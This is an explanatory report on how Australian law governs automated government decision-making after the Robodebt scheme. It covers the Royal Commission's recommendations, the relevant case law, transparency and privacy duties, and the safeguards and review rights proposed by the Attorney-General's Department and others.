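# Australia's legal framework for automated government decisions after Robodebt

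## What did the Robodebt Royal Commission ask for, and what law applies now?

Automated decision-making (ADM) means using a computer program to carry out all or part of an administrative decision or action. Australian federal agencies have used it for more than two decades in fields including social security, migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. No single Act governs ADM. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry into a welfare debt program that had calculated debts unlawfully for years, urged the Government to consider one consistent legal framework for ADM. The Attorney-General's Department (the department) leads that work. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and was still developing the proposed rules (the framework) in 2026. Parliament has yet to enact them.

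### How Robodebt produced false debts

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which then paid social security benefits through Centrelink, piloted Robodebt in 2015 and launched it online in full in September 2016. The Commission's overview chapter, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the program worked. DHS took the pay that employers had reported to the tax office, compared it by computer with the income that people had declared while on benefits, and told them to explain any discrepancy online. If a person did not reply, could not explain the gap, or confirmed the tax-office figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the entire financial year. If the averaged amount exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit, DHS assumed an overpayment and raised a debt.

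Suppose a person earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$500 in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and truthfully declared nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight (figures invented for illustration), the program calculates an overpayment of A$175 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$2,275 in all. The 10 per cent penalty that DHS added to such debts brings the bill to about A$2,500, although the person owes nothing.

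The Social Security Act 1991 ties entitlement to actual income in each fortnight, so that support arrives when people need it. An annual total cannot establish fortnightly income unless other evidence shows that the pay was steady. Averaging was therefore not unlawful in itself. Officers had used it occasionally before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information, according to the department's own summary of the Commission's report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. The same summary includes a 2014 DHS analysis, done before the scheme began, in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the debt staff calculated by hand. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were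 particularly exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

Before automation, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, checking records and asking employers for details. Robodebt set out to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and by late 2016 DHS was sending 20,000 notifications a week. Robodebt also moved the burden of proof onto recipients, some of whom had to find payslips five years old, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS had reason to expect that it would decide most cases by averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online program. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" had been a key factor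 in the harm.

Recipients could challenge a debt in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, since replaced by the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal offered merits review, in which a reviewer reconsiders the decision and may replace it with the correct or preferable one. Tribunal members set aside a number of Robodebts because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. DHS fixed those cases but kept averaging other recipients' incomes. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

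The Government changed its position only in response to judicial review, in which a court checks whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, DHS recalculated the debt to nil to try to end the case. In the second, Amato, the Government settled, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement was formalised, the responsible minister announced that the Government would stop raising debts on such data alone. In 2020 it undertook to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts of A$1.751 billion.

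### The two recommendations and the Government's answer

Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered the report on 7 July 2023. Two of its recommendations cover automated decision-making (ADM) across government. In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the Commonwealth to "consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. It also listed three things that should be in place wherever agencies use ADM, one of which concerns business rules, the written rules a program applies to turn law and policy into an outcome. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the Commonwealth to consider a body to oversee ADM.

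The Government replied in November 2023 in its *Government Response* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2023). The table lists the Government's undertakings beside the Commission's requests.

| What the Commission asked for | What the Government undertook |
|---|---|
| 17.1: consider law reform to create one consistent framework | To "consider opportunities" for that reform, so that automation operates ethically, without bias and with safeguards |
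| 17.1: a clear path to review for people whom a decision affects | To include review pathways in that consideration |
| 17.1: notices on departmental websites that ADM is in use, with a plain-language account of how it works | To include transparency about the use and workings of ADM in that consideration |
| 17.1: business rules and algorithms open to independent experts | To consider transparency that would "enable independent scrutiny", with no express promise to release rules or algorithms |
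| 17.2: consider a new or expanded body with power to monitor and audit ADM, covering its technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability | To consider such a body, and to ensure "appropriate oversight" of automation in service delivery |

The Government "accepted in principle" the recommendations it wanted to consider further or carry out another way, and "accepted" the rest, including Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. In those two, the Commission had asked it only to consider a new law and a new body, so accepting them did not commit it to creating either. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported at the time that ministers would consider drafting a legal framework and setting up an agency to audit automated decision-making.

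In the introduction to the same document, the Government said it had "committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework" in line with the Commission's principles. This is firmer than its answer to recommendation 17.1, and can fairly be read as a commitment to work on a framework, with no deadline and its contents still undecided. The Government made no comparable commitment to create an auditor. The Commission also worded the three features in recommendation 17.1 more firmly than the recommendation's opening sentence. It wrote that review paths, website notices and open business rules "should" exist where agencies use ADM, which agencies were already doing.

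Each of those features addresses something that went wrong. DHS's debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could hardly tell what they would be asking a tribunal to review. The case for opening business rules to independent experts is more complicated, because one outside body had already examined Robodebt's rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reviewed them in 2017 and concluded that they accurately captured the legislative requirements. DHS staff had contributed heavily to the Ombudsman's report. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had first provided a legal advice that supported averaging, and it produced a contrary advice from 2014 only when the Ombudsman pressed for it. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman had access to the rules but left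 the underlying legal question alone. This is a reason to read the two recommendations together, since whoever examines the rules needs the independence and power to test them against the law.

### What the present law requires

Administrative law applied to Robodebt even though the scheme was automated. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) explains that the requirements of administrative law are the same for human and automated decisions. An agency must act consistently with the legislation that gives it power, consider what is relevant and disregard what is not. A decision that breaches these requirements may be invalid. However, complaints and court cases start after a decision, so a program can harm a great many people before one of them wins. The department acknowledged this weakness with Robodebt in mind.

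The law also doesn't depend on whether a program uses artificial intelligence (AI). The department treats AI as a class of systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Agencies can use AI for work that involves no decisions about people, and most federal ADM uses no AI, only rules-based systems that apply fixed "if this, then that" rules written by people. In the department's example, a program reads an applicant's age from identity documents and approves a payment if the applicant is over 18. Machine learning, a form of AI, derives its rules from patterns in past data. If a payment were available only for charitable purposes, a machine learning program would infer from earlier applications whether a new one qualifies, and even its programmers might be unable to explain a particular result. Robodebt's rule, which divided a year's pay by the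 number of fortnights, was fixed and easy to explain, but it was still the wrong rule.

Parliament has granted the authority to automate decisions piece by piece, so it varies from Act to Act. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the Government's bills, and under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) a system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. Ordinary office automation, such as sorting a minister's mail, does not. A desktop review by the department found 46 instances of primary legislation with provisions that authorise automated decision-making. That figure does not show how many automated programs agencies run or how many decisions those programs make. It also leaves out regulations, some of which provide for decisions by electronic means.

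The provisions differ in wording and scope. Many refer to a "computer program", while the Australian Passports Act 2005 refers to "methods (including technologies)". In AustLII's text of the *National Health Act 1953* (1953), section 101B lets the Minister arrange for programs to take "administrative action", which covers decisions and the exercise of official powers, functions and duties. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, describes section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 as covering making decisions, exercising powers and complying with obligations. Other Acts authorise automation only for specific decisions. An agency that administers several Acts may therefore have to work under different permissions.

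Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which Parliament inserted in 2001, only empowers the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. It was in force throughout Robodebt and did not prevent it. Allowing a program to make a decision does not change what the law requires of that decision, which in Robodebt's case was evidence of actual fortnightly income.

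The department's example of fuller drafting is the Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024, which received assent on 5 September 2024. It provides for a register of sender IDs, the names that organisations display in place of a phone number on text messages. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the communications regulator, may automate actions under the scheme, but its chair must publish on its website that the arrangement exists and which provisions it covers. According to ACMA's *Notice about use of computer programs for SMS Sender ID Register decisions*, the acting chair made an arrangement on 31 October 2025 that covers approvals on objective criteria and leaves refusals and any decision that calls for discretion to people. Had DHS worked under a similar limit, its program could have flagged discrepancies but could not have raised a debt by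 itself. The comparison has limits because approving a sender name is far simpler than assessing a welfare entitlement.

Drafters now steer new laws towards the fuller model. OPC tells agencies to consult the department before seeking a provision that authorises ADM, to nominate a responsible person by position or title, and to expect the provision to include transparency requirements and safeguards. The nominated person, often a minister or agency head, is legally responsible for the program's decisions. OPC's guidance shapes future bills and is not a statement of official policy. Section 6A and the other older provisions remain in force unchanged while the department develops the framework.

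Agencies also have detailed but non-binding advice on good practice. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body on administrative law that later lost its funding, published a report on automated assistance in decision-making with 27 best-practice principles. A working group from several agencies turned the report into a practical guide in 2007. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the federal privacy regulator and the department jointly produced the current edition, *Automated Decision Making* (2025). It advises agencies to take legal advice before they automate any exercise of judgement, to test business rules, and to plan how they will find and correct errors. It also explains that a system must comply with both the authority to automate a decision and the law governing the decision itself, two requirements that an agency could confuse when relying on section 6A.

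The Council had already advised, in its seventh principle, that agencies must build automated systems to comply with administrative law if the resulting decisions are to be lawful. That principle had been in print for more than ten years when DHS ran its first pilots, yet the Commission found that Robodebt fell short of it. This history is the strongest argument for moving at least some of the guidance into legislation, where a court can enforce it.

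### How the department consulted

The Attorney-General's Department held its consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. It published the consultation paper with a plain-language summary, ran a short online survey, and translated the summary and survey into seven languages. The department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) lists 41 public submissions, 20 survey responses, 8 roundtable meetings and 3 bilateral discussions. Legal experts, computer scientists, state and territory agencies, businesses and advocacy groups took part. On its consultation web page, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), the department reports speaking with 46 stakeholders.

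The department reported the survey in percentages, but with only 20 respondents, each person accounts for five percentage points. The 50 per cent who favoured stricter rules for ADM than for human decision-makers outnumbered the 40 per cent who favoured the same rules for both by two people. A random sample of 20 would have a margin of error of roughly 22 points in either direction, and this sample was not random. The department invited anyone interested to respond, so people who follow government consultations or have a grievance were more likely to take part. Four respondents gave Canberra as their location and only one gave New South Wales, the most populous state. Of the six who described an experience with ADM, four called it negative or very negative, which may reflect how agencies use ADM or merely who chose to respond.

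The department kept the survey separate from its list of key themes, which it drew from the submissions, roundtables and bilateral discussions. Those contributors selected themselves too, or the department selected them, so counting their views would show little more about public opinion than the survey does. Readers can judge the arguments on their merits, regardless of how many people made them.

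## Which automated decisions would be covered, and what would agencies have to disclose?

The Attorney-General's Department cannot settle what agencies must disclose until it settles which uses of automated decision-making the framework covers. Existing Acts differ on whether computer programs may only make decisions or may also take other administrative action. The department acknowledged in its consultation paper that the boundary between the two is often unclear, and wanted to clarify it so that the right safeguards apply to each kind of automation.

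### Final decisions or all administrative action

The narrower option would follow *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*, a 1990 High Court case about which decisions courts can review under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. Under *Bond*, a decision is final, or "operative and determinative", such as the grant or refusal of a licence. An official's intermediate conclusion usually does not count, unless the statute governing the decision provides for that conclusion separately and it resolves a substantive issue.

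The broader option would cover all administrative action, including holding a hearing, investigating a matter or monitoring someone's conduct. The department expects it to cover most government actions that affect individuals. It would also cover actions that do not directly affect anyone's rights, for which agencies would bear compliance costs without a clear benefit to the public.

The narrower option could miss actions like Robodebt's first notices, which only asked people to explain a discrepancy. Because the notices did not settle whether anyone owed money, they would probably have fallen outside the *Bond* test, even though they led to the later debt decisions. This favours broad coverage with lighter duties for low-risk actions. The department asked submitters whether safeguards should vary with risk.

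### When an official only signs

Many programs assist an official without making the final decision. The department gave five examples.

| What the program does | What the official does |
|---|---|
| Extracts data without analysing it | Reviews the data and decides |
| Analyses data and produces prompts | Analyses the information and decides |
| Analyses data and recommends a decision | Agrees and signs, with little or no analysis |
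| Analyses data and proposes a decision | Analyses the program's work and signs |
| Fills in a decision letter from data that a person has entered | Reviews the letter and signs |

In each case a person formally makes the decision, so rules that cover only fully automated decisions would not apply. But an official who signs a recommendation without analysing it provides no check on the program, and any error will reach the person affected. The department accepted that some automation influences the outcome so heavily that it may need the same safeguards as a fully automated decision. It did not specify which kinds, but unexamined recommendations are the clearest candidate. If the safeguards did not cover them, an agency could avoid the framework by having someone sign each result.

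A real check is hard to tell from a nominal one, since both leave the same signature on file. The department also warned that ADM can de-skill staff and encourage them to rely on the computer by default, so a careful check may become nominal over time. One possible test is how often officials depart from the program's recommendations, though a low rate could also mean the program is good.

Parliament has already drawn a line of this kind in the privacy duty that starts on 10 December 2026. It extends to programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision. In *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and freedom of information, contrasts two spreadsheet formulas. One scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and staff rely on the score to decide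 whom to help first. This meets the test because the score is a key factor in the human decision. The other calculates a person's age from their date of birth, which is too minor to count as substantial. The OAIC asked for views on a harder, fictional case in which a chatbot summarises each applicant's profile and recommends whether the person is eligible, and aged-care staff then make the final decision.

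### Pintarich and the letter that was not a decision

A pre-filled letter raises a different problem when no official reads it before it is sent. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, decided by the Federal Court of Australia in 2018, concerned Joseph Pintarich, who owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the ATO to cancel the interest. An ATO officer typed details into a template for bulk letters, and on 8 December 2014 the ATO sent the resulting letter, which the officer had not read. It offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time. The ATO later told him it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

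Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again. All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but called the circumstances "quite unusual" and thought them unlikely to arise very often. On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

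Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Kerr reasoned that if the officer had dictated a letter and signed a wrongly typed version without checking it, the ATO would have been bound, and that using a computer template made no difference. He doubted that such cases would stay rare as people and automated systems shared more of the work. He thought the usual expectation that a decision involves a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

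Kerr's test is more practical for the public, who can see a letter but not an officer's thoughts. But the majority's test protects public revenue from a template error that no official intended. Huggins (2018) wrote in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that the case raises the question of how well traditional doctrines still fit the digital age.

The *Pintarich* ruling may matter less where Parliament has authorised a computer program to make decisions. Kerr pointed to section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer's decision is treated as the agency's own. No such provision was at issue in *Pintarich*, where an officer was using a letter template.

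The judges in *Pintarich* had to work out whether anyone had made a decision at all, whereas *Bond* concerns whether a step is final enough for a court to review. If the framework covered all administrative action, sending the letter might count, and the ATO might then have to notify Pintarich that a computer had produced it, but he would still have no decision to hold the ATO to. To fix this, the framework would also have to define when a computer-generated letter takes effect as a decision.

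### Four ways to tell the public

The Attorney-General's Department considered four main kinds of disclosure and suggested that, under each, agencies might be exempt where disclosure would affect national security or reveal trade secrets or other commercially valuable information. According to the department's August 2025 summary of responses, contributors wanted transparency to apply generally, with exceptions for sensitive information. The summary grouped responses by theme and did not attribute views to particular submitters.

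The simplest option is for an agency to state on its website that it uses ADM and explain in plain language how the process works. The Commission asked for this in recommendation 17.1, and the SMS Sender ID law already requires a basic version. The department thought this could open ADM to outside scrutiny and build public confidence. Its main reservation was that people do not typically look for such information on government websites or in legislation.

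The Freedom of Information Act 1982 already requires most agencies to publish the operational information that helps them make decisions affecting the public. In October 2025 the OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies that have statutory authority to use ADM. Only four (17 per cent) disclosed in the information they publish under the Act that they used ADM in decision-making. Outside sources suggested that another two probably used it without disclosing it. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 used it. Some of those 17 may not, so the figures do not prove widespread non-compliance, but they show that an outsider usually cannot find out. The OAIC recommended that every authorised agency publish which Act authorises it to use ADM, whether it does so, and a list of the decisions involved, with examples. An express duty in the framework would make those recommendations binding.

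Agencies could also report statistics on their use of ADM on their own websites, in annual reports or to a central register. The department did not object in principle, but noted that the options differ in how often the data would appear, how easily the public could find it and how easily analysts could combine it across government. A central register would make the data easiest to combine, and a private member's bill would create a public one. The register could also show how many automated programs agencies run. Raw totals would be a poor measure of quality. Figures on how many automated decisions reviewers overturn would be more useful, and in Robodebt's case they might have exposed the pattern that stayed hidden because tribunal rulings were unpublished.

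Publishing business rules and algorithms is the most contested option. The department raised several objections:

- Fraudsters could shape their claims to fit the published rules.
- Attackers could learn about weaknesses in a system's security, or about sensitive law enforcement methods.
- Publication could infringe a supplier's intellectual property or reveal its trade secrets.
- Most people could not understand published code, and some AI systems have no business rules to publish.

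The department suggested publishing the rules or principles behind an algorithm, or case studies of how the system works, instead of the algorithm itself. It also noted that freedom of information law already protects some of this material. The law exempts trade secrets from release, but it exempts information that would undermine an agency's audits or operations only conditionally, so the agency must weigh the public benefit of releasing that information against the benefit of withholding it.

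The fraud objection is strong for rules that select cases for investigation, because someone who knew the size of discrepancy that triggers a check could stay just below it. The objection is much weaker for rules that calculate what a person is entitled to or owes, since these should follow legislation that anyone can read. Knowing that DHS averaged annual income would have done little to help a dishonest claimant, but it would have let a lawyer compare the method with the Social Security Act. The security and trade-secret objections apply mainly to public release. The Commission asked for rules to be available for "independent expert scrutiny", which an agency could also provide through confidential access.

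The OAIC describes a joint submission to the Royal Commission from the Gradient Institute, the Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, and the Australasian Society for Computers and the Law. The groups used a published "trust framework" for government AI and ADM to show how agencies could have reduced Robodebt's harms. Under that framework, an agency should consider how an affected person can understand the rules and evidence behind a decision and how they led to it. The OAIC also cites the Rules as Code movement, whose supporters want the public to be able to see and question the rules behind ADM.

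The fourth option is written notice to each person affected by an automated decision. It would reach people who never look at an agency's website. An agency could give notice with the decision or beforehand, for instance by asking applicants to acknowledge that a program will assess their application. The department was concerned about notification fatigue, in which people receive so many notices about minor or routine decisions that the notices lose their meaning. It also questioned what recipients could do with the information. Contributors to the consultation wanted notices to state how much ADM was used, which would help a person tell whether a computer had done a calculation or refused their application. Putting the notice in the decision letter would limit fatigue, because the agency has to send that letter anyway.

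The department's survey asked about several of these measures. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, out of 20.

| What the agency would do | Very important | Important | Neutral | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the person about ADM along with the decision | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Explain why the system made the decision | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Publish statistics on its use of ADM | 15 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
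| State on its website that it uses ADM for certain services | 15 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Describe on its website how the program makes decisions | 15 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

No respondent called any of these measures unimportant, but differences of one or two people are too small to show which matters most. The survey results include no question about publishing business rules, the most disputed option. Of the thirteen respondents who knew that agencies use ADM, five were not aware of any automated decision about themselves, though without individual notice they had no sure way of knowing. In the OAIC's own research, 89 per cent of Australians wanted a right to know when ADM that could affect them uses their personal information.

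### The privacy duty from 10 December 2026

One disclosure duty will take effect without waiting for the framework. Parliament created it in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, and it applies to federal agencies and to most businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million. According to the OAIC, it arises when three conditions hold:

- The organisation has arranged for a program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
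- The decision could reasonably be expected to affect an individual's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

The organisation's privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information that such programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they substantially help a person make. Refusing or failing to decide also counts as a decision. An agency that buys a system from a supplier can still be responsible, because the duty falls on whoever arranged for the program to make the decision or assist with it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty applies to decisions made after it starts, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

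The duty does not require an organisation to explain a decision, notify the individual, answer requests for information or let anyone contest the result. The organisation may also leave out commercial-in-confidence information about its systems. Had the duty applied to Robodebt, DHS would have had to disclose that a program used income data in decisions about debts, but not that the program averaged the income. Western Australia's privacy law sets a higher standard. From 1 July 2026, bodies covered by that law that use ADM to make significant decisions about people must notify those people, explain on request how they use ADM, and let them ask for human intervention.

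### The missing right to ask how a decision was made

Proposal 19.3 of the Privacy Act Review, a federal government review of privacy law, would narrow this gap by letting individuals request meaningful information about how an organisation makes substantially automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Government agreed to the proposal in September 2023. The 2024 Act implemented two related proposals, 19.1 and 19.2, through the new rules for privacy policies. In its ADM consultation paper, the department left 19.3 for broader privacy reform and for further consideration alongside the framework.

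The next privacy bill did not take up the right. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), an exposure draft released for comment, has six schedules covering definitions, the handling of personal information, data security, access and erasure, research, and information processors. None is devoted to automated decisions. The right is also absent from the overview of measures in the department's accompanying consultation paper, *Privacy Reform*, although the package contains roughly 40 proposals. The consultation ran from 31 August to 18 September 2026, and the department described the bill on its consultation web page as still subject to further government consideration.

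The draft's general test could encourage openness. It would require organisations to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable", taking into account whether they are transparent about how and why they handle it. But this part of the test would not apply where an Australian law requires or authorises the handling, as it often does when an agency administers benefits, visas or taxes. Even where it did apply, it would not entitle anyone to an explanation of a particular decision.

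## What safeguards and rights of review were proposed, and would they work?

Because telling people that an agency uses ADM does not stop a faulty program from harming them, the Attorney-General's Department proposed safeguards at four stages: before an agency launches a system, while the system runs, when it makes each decision, and afterwards. Complaints and appeals come in the last stage, which is too late for many people. The department cited two legal academics, Yee-Fui Ng and Stephen Gray, who had argued for safeguards from the design stage onwards. It reasoned that early checks could catch faults before they did serious harm, reduce the Government's legal liability, and spare recipients some of the work of finding an agency's mistakes.

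### Checks before launch and during operation

Federal agencies already have a general duty to manage risk. The framework could also require them to assess the specific risks of automated decision-making (ADM), such as breaches of privacy or human rights, before they launch a system. In his January 2025 submission, the Commonwealth Ombudsman saw merit in this but warned that prescribing a form of risk assessment guarantees nothing. He wanted legislation to make clear when agencies should and should not use ADM, with risk assessment as a supplement.

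In July 2026, the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, repeated its advice that an agency should have to assess whether a system is suitable before automating a statutory power. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney proposed independent review and approval in its January 2025 submission, modelled on a process in New South Wales. Independent approval is the stronger check, because an agency that assesses its own project can record a serious risk and go ahead anyway.

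The department suggested that systems in operation have regular internal and external audits, good record-keeping, and updates when the law changes. AIIA (2025), a technology industry body, preferred audits to publishing algorithms and suggested that agencies report error rates every year. The Law Council pointed to the British Post Office, whose unwarranted confidence in its Horizon computer system took more than two decades to correct.

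HTI gave an Australian example of the kind of fault an audit could find. Services Australia, the successor to DHS, relied on a program that stopped a last-resort payment to refugees on the original expiry date of their visas, even though migration law treated those visas as valid while renewals were pending. Refugees went without the payment for months and had to reapply even after the mistake came to light.

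The department also suggested a duty for whoever authorises or controls a system. That person might have to take reasonable steps to ensure that automated decisions fit the objects of the Act and rest on grounds or information on which an officer could have made them. Or they might only have to be satisfied that the system would be programmed to comply with administrative law. The reasonable-steps duty is more demanding, because it requires the person to act and the program to rely on the evidence an officer would need. HTI argued that officials should simply be as responsible for an automated decision as for one they made themselves.

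### When a person has to step in

If an application did not fit the programmed rules, the system could ask for more information and refer the case to an officer. For particularly sensitive decisions, the department considered letting programs make only favourable decisions and refer any potentially adverse ones to a person. It objected that referral would add cost and delay without helping anyone where the law leaves no discretion and the outcome would not change.

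HTI replied that an error often becomes apparent only once a person checks the decision. The department's objection is sound when the facts are certain, for instance when an applicant is plainly under the minimum age. It is weaker when the program may use the wrong facts or apply the wrong rule, even if the law allows only one answer. HTI also suggested having staff check a small percentage of fully automated decisions, which could uncover errors that nobody had complained about.

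Error-checking is not enough for discretionary decisions, because the law may require an officer to weigh individual circumstances such as family violence. The Ombudsman would prohibit agencies from automating these decisions. He considered an exception for agencies that could guarantee compliance with administrative law, but was not persuaded that any could give a meaningful and binding guarantee, or promise prompt redress if the system failed.

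HTI would allow rare exceptions, such as emergency payments after a disaster, provided the criteria were narrow and objective, the system favoured approvals, and people could seek human review. That seems reasonable, since waiting for an officer could do more harm than an occasional overpayment. HTI would also accept programs that remind staff of a discretion without narrowing it. It would allow AI in administrative decisions only if an agency could show that the system follows the legislation over time, does not start treating identical cases differently, and can produce reasons or help an official do so.

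### Replacing a wrong decision

A substitution power would let an official replace a computer-made decision without waiting for an appeal. The department described three possible grounds.

| When an official could act | What the new decision would be | Where this would fit best |
|---|---|---|
| The automated decision is incorrect | The only decision that the facts and law allow | Objective criteria with no discretion |
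| The automated decision is undesirable | The correct or preferable choice among several lawful ones | Decisions involving discretion or evaluation |
| The new decision would be more favourable | One that leaves the person better off | A high risk of unfairness to the person and a low risk of windfalls from computer errors |

Existing laws differ on when an official can replace a computer's decision. HTI noted that the Export Control Act 2020 allows it once the official concludes that the decision was wrong. The Migration Act 1958 and the Australian Citizenship Act 2007 require both that the program was not functioning correctly and that the new decision is more favourable. These conditions protect people from losing what a program has granted them, but a malfunction test could miss a program that works as designed but applies an unlawful rule, as Robodebt's did.

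Most existing ADM provisions do not oblige officials to replace a decision when they find an error in it. The department noted that a new decision may be pointless if, for example, the event the original concerned has already happened. It suggested requiring officials to consider replacing a decision whenever they identify an error. HTI would also require them to record any choice to leave an incorrect decision in place.

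HTI wants agencies to notify everyone affected by an error, because people who do not know about it may not ask for a correction. It cited a 2023 Ombudsman report on computer errors in up to 47,488 child support assessments. Services Australia initially planned to tell only two-thirds of the people affected, an approach the Ombudsman rejected. In his submission on the framework, the Ombudsman advised agencies to prepare remedies on the same scale as the possible errors, such as waiving large numbers of debts at once.

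The date a correction takes effect can matter as much as the correction itself. If a program wrongly refuses a payment in March and an officer reverses the refusal in September, that date determines whether the person receives six months of arrears. Most automated decision-making provisions do not specify the date, while some other laws have complex backdating rules. The department recognised that it would be difficult to set one rule for very different schemes. A workable default might be to backdate favourable corrections to the date of the original decision unless an Act provides otherwise.

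Correcting an error can also hurt someone who relied on it. Some laws outside automated decision-making require an agency to waive a debt caused by its own mistake if the person received the money in good faith and repaying it would cause them severe financial hardship. Others treat a person's non-compliant actions as compliant. The department suggested that the framework could include similar protections, balanced against the interests of third parties and the public. Such a rule might have helped Pintarich, who borrowed money to pay the sum in the tax office's letter. The department also considered giving people an express right to respond before an official replaces a decision.

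HTI thought separate rules for different settings would overcomplicate the power to replace decisions. It proposed a general principle that officials may substitute the correct or preferable decision, provided it is no less accurate than the original and does not leave the person worse off without clear justification. This would be easier to apply, but Parliament would still have to set the date of effect.

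### Reasons and merits review

Australian common law gives people no general right to reasons for a decision, but legislation often grants one, including for decisions that the Administrative Review Tribunal can review. The department wanted to preserve those rights for automated decisions but thought an extra right to reasons would often duplicate them. HTI wants agencies to explain significant decisions in plain language when they first notify people of them. Under its proposal, anyone with a legal right to reasons could also request a technical explanation that an expert could check.

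The Law Council would require every automated decision to be explainable in a human-readable statement of reasons, backed by a full audit trail. This requirement could rule out some machine-learning systems. The Ombudsman was prepared to accept this, and suggested the law could prohibit automated decision-making where an agency cannot provide enough transparency.

The department outlined three models of merits review:

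- **Internal and external review of every automated decision.** People could ask both the agency and the tribunal to reconsider, even if the same decision by an officer would carry no right of review.
- **External review of every automated decision.** People could go to the tribunal, but the framework would not guarantee them an internal review first.
- **External review only where it would apply to a human decision.** Automation would neither create nor remove a right to go to the tribunal.

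The Law Society of New South Wales supported a right to internal and external review, with a human reviewer who could override the program. HTI preferred to give automated decisions the same external review rights as human decisions and to make internal review more accessible. Universal review would protect more people but could send more cases to an already busy tribunal system. Legal scholar Janina Boughey (2026) wrote in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Any new right to review would need matching funding.

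In the department's survey, 18 of the 20 respondents called the ability to request a review very important, and the other two did not answer. Seventeen said the same about having a person who could fix errors, while one called this unimportant. The survey also asked about two preventive measures, rules to make sure systems work correctly and rules on assessing risks before launch. Eleven respondents thought each would be very helpful, and three thought each would be unhelpful. The two sets of questions used different scales, so the results cannot show that people prefer remedies to prevention.

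### Exemptions, risk tiers and uniform rules

The department suggested that the possible exemptions from disclosure might also apply to safeguards. But the need to keep a system confidential doesn't justify leaving it untested. HTI opposed exempting whole classes of agency. It would require agencies to apply to an independent adjudicator case by case, much as they would for a warrant. The Ombudsman noted that the tribunal already reviews security assessments by ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, while protecting secret information. According to the department's summary, contributors wanted exemptions only in exceptional circumstances, such as national security, law enforcement or protecting someone from harm.

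The department also raised the possibility of stricter safeguards for riskier uses, such as mandatory human referral and review rights for discretionary decisions. HTI supported a risk-based approach. The Law Society wanted transparency and accountability to depend on a system's purpose, not on the technology it uses. The Ombudsman preferred to apply safeguards broadly because agencies sometimes fail to recognise effects outside their own field. The framework could combine these approaches by applying basic duties to every system and further duties to high-risk ones. But someone outside the agency should check the risk rating, since DHS could have described its first Robodebt notices as harmless requests for information.

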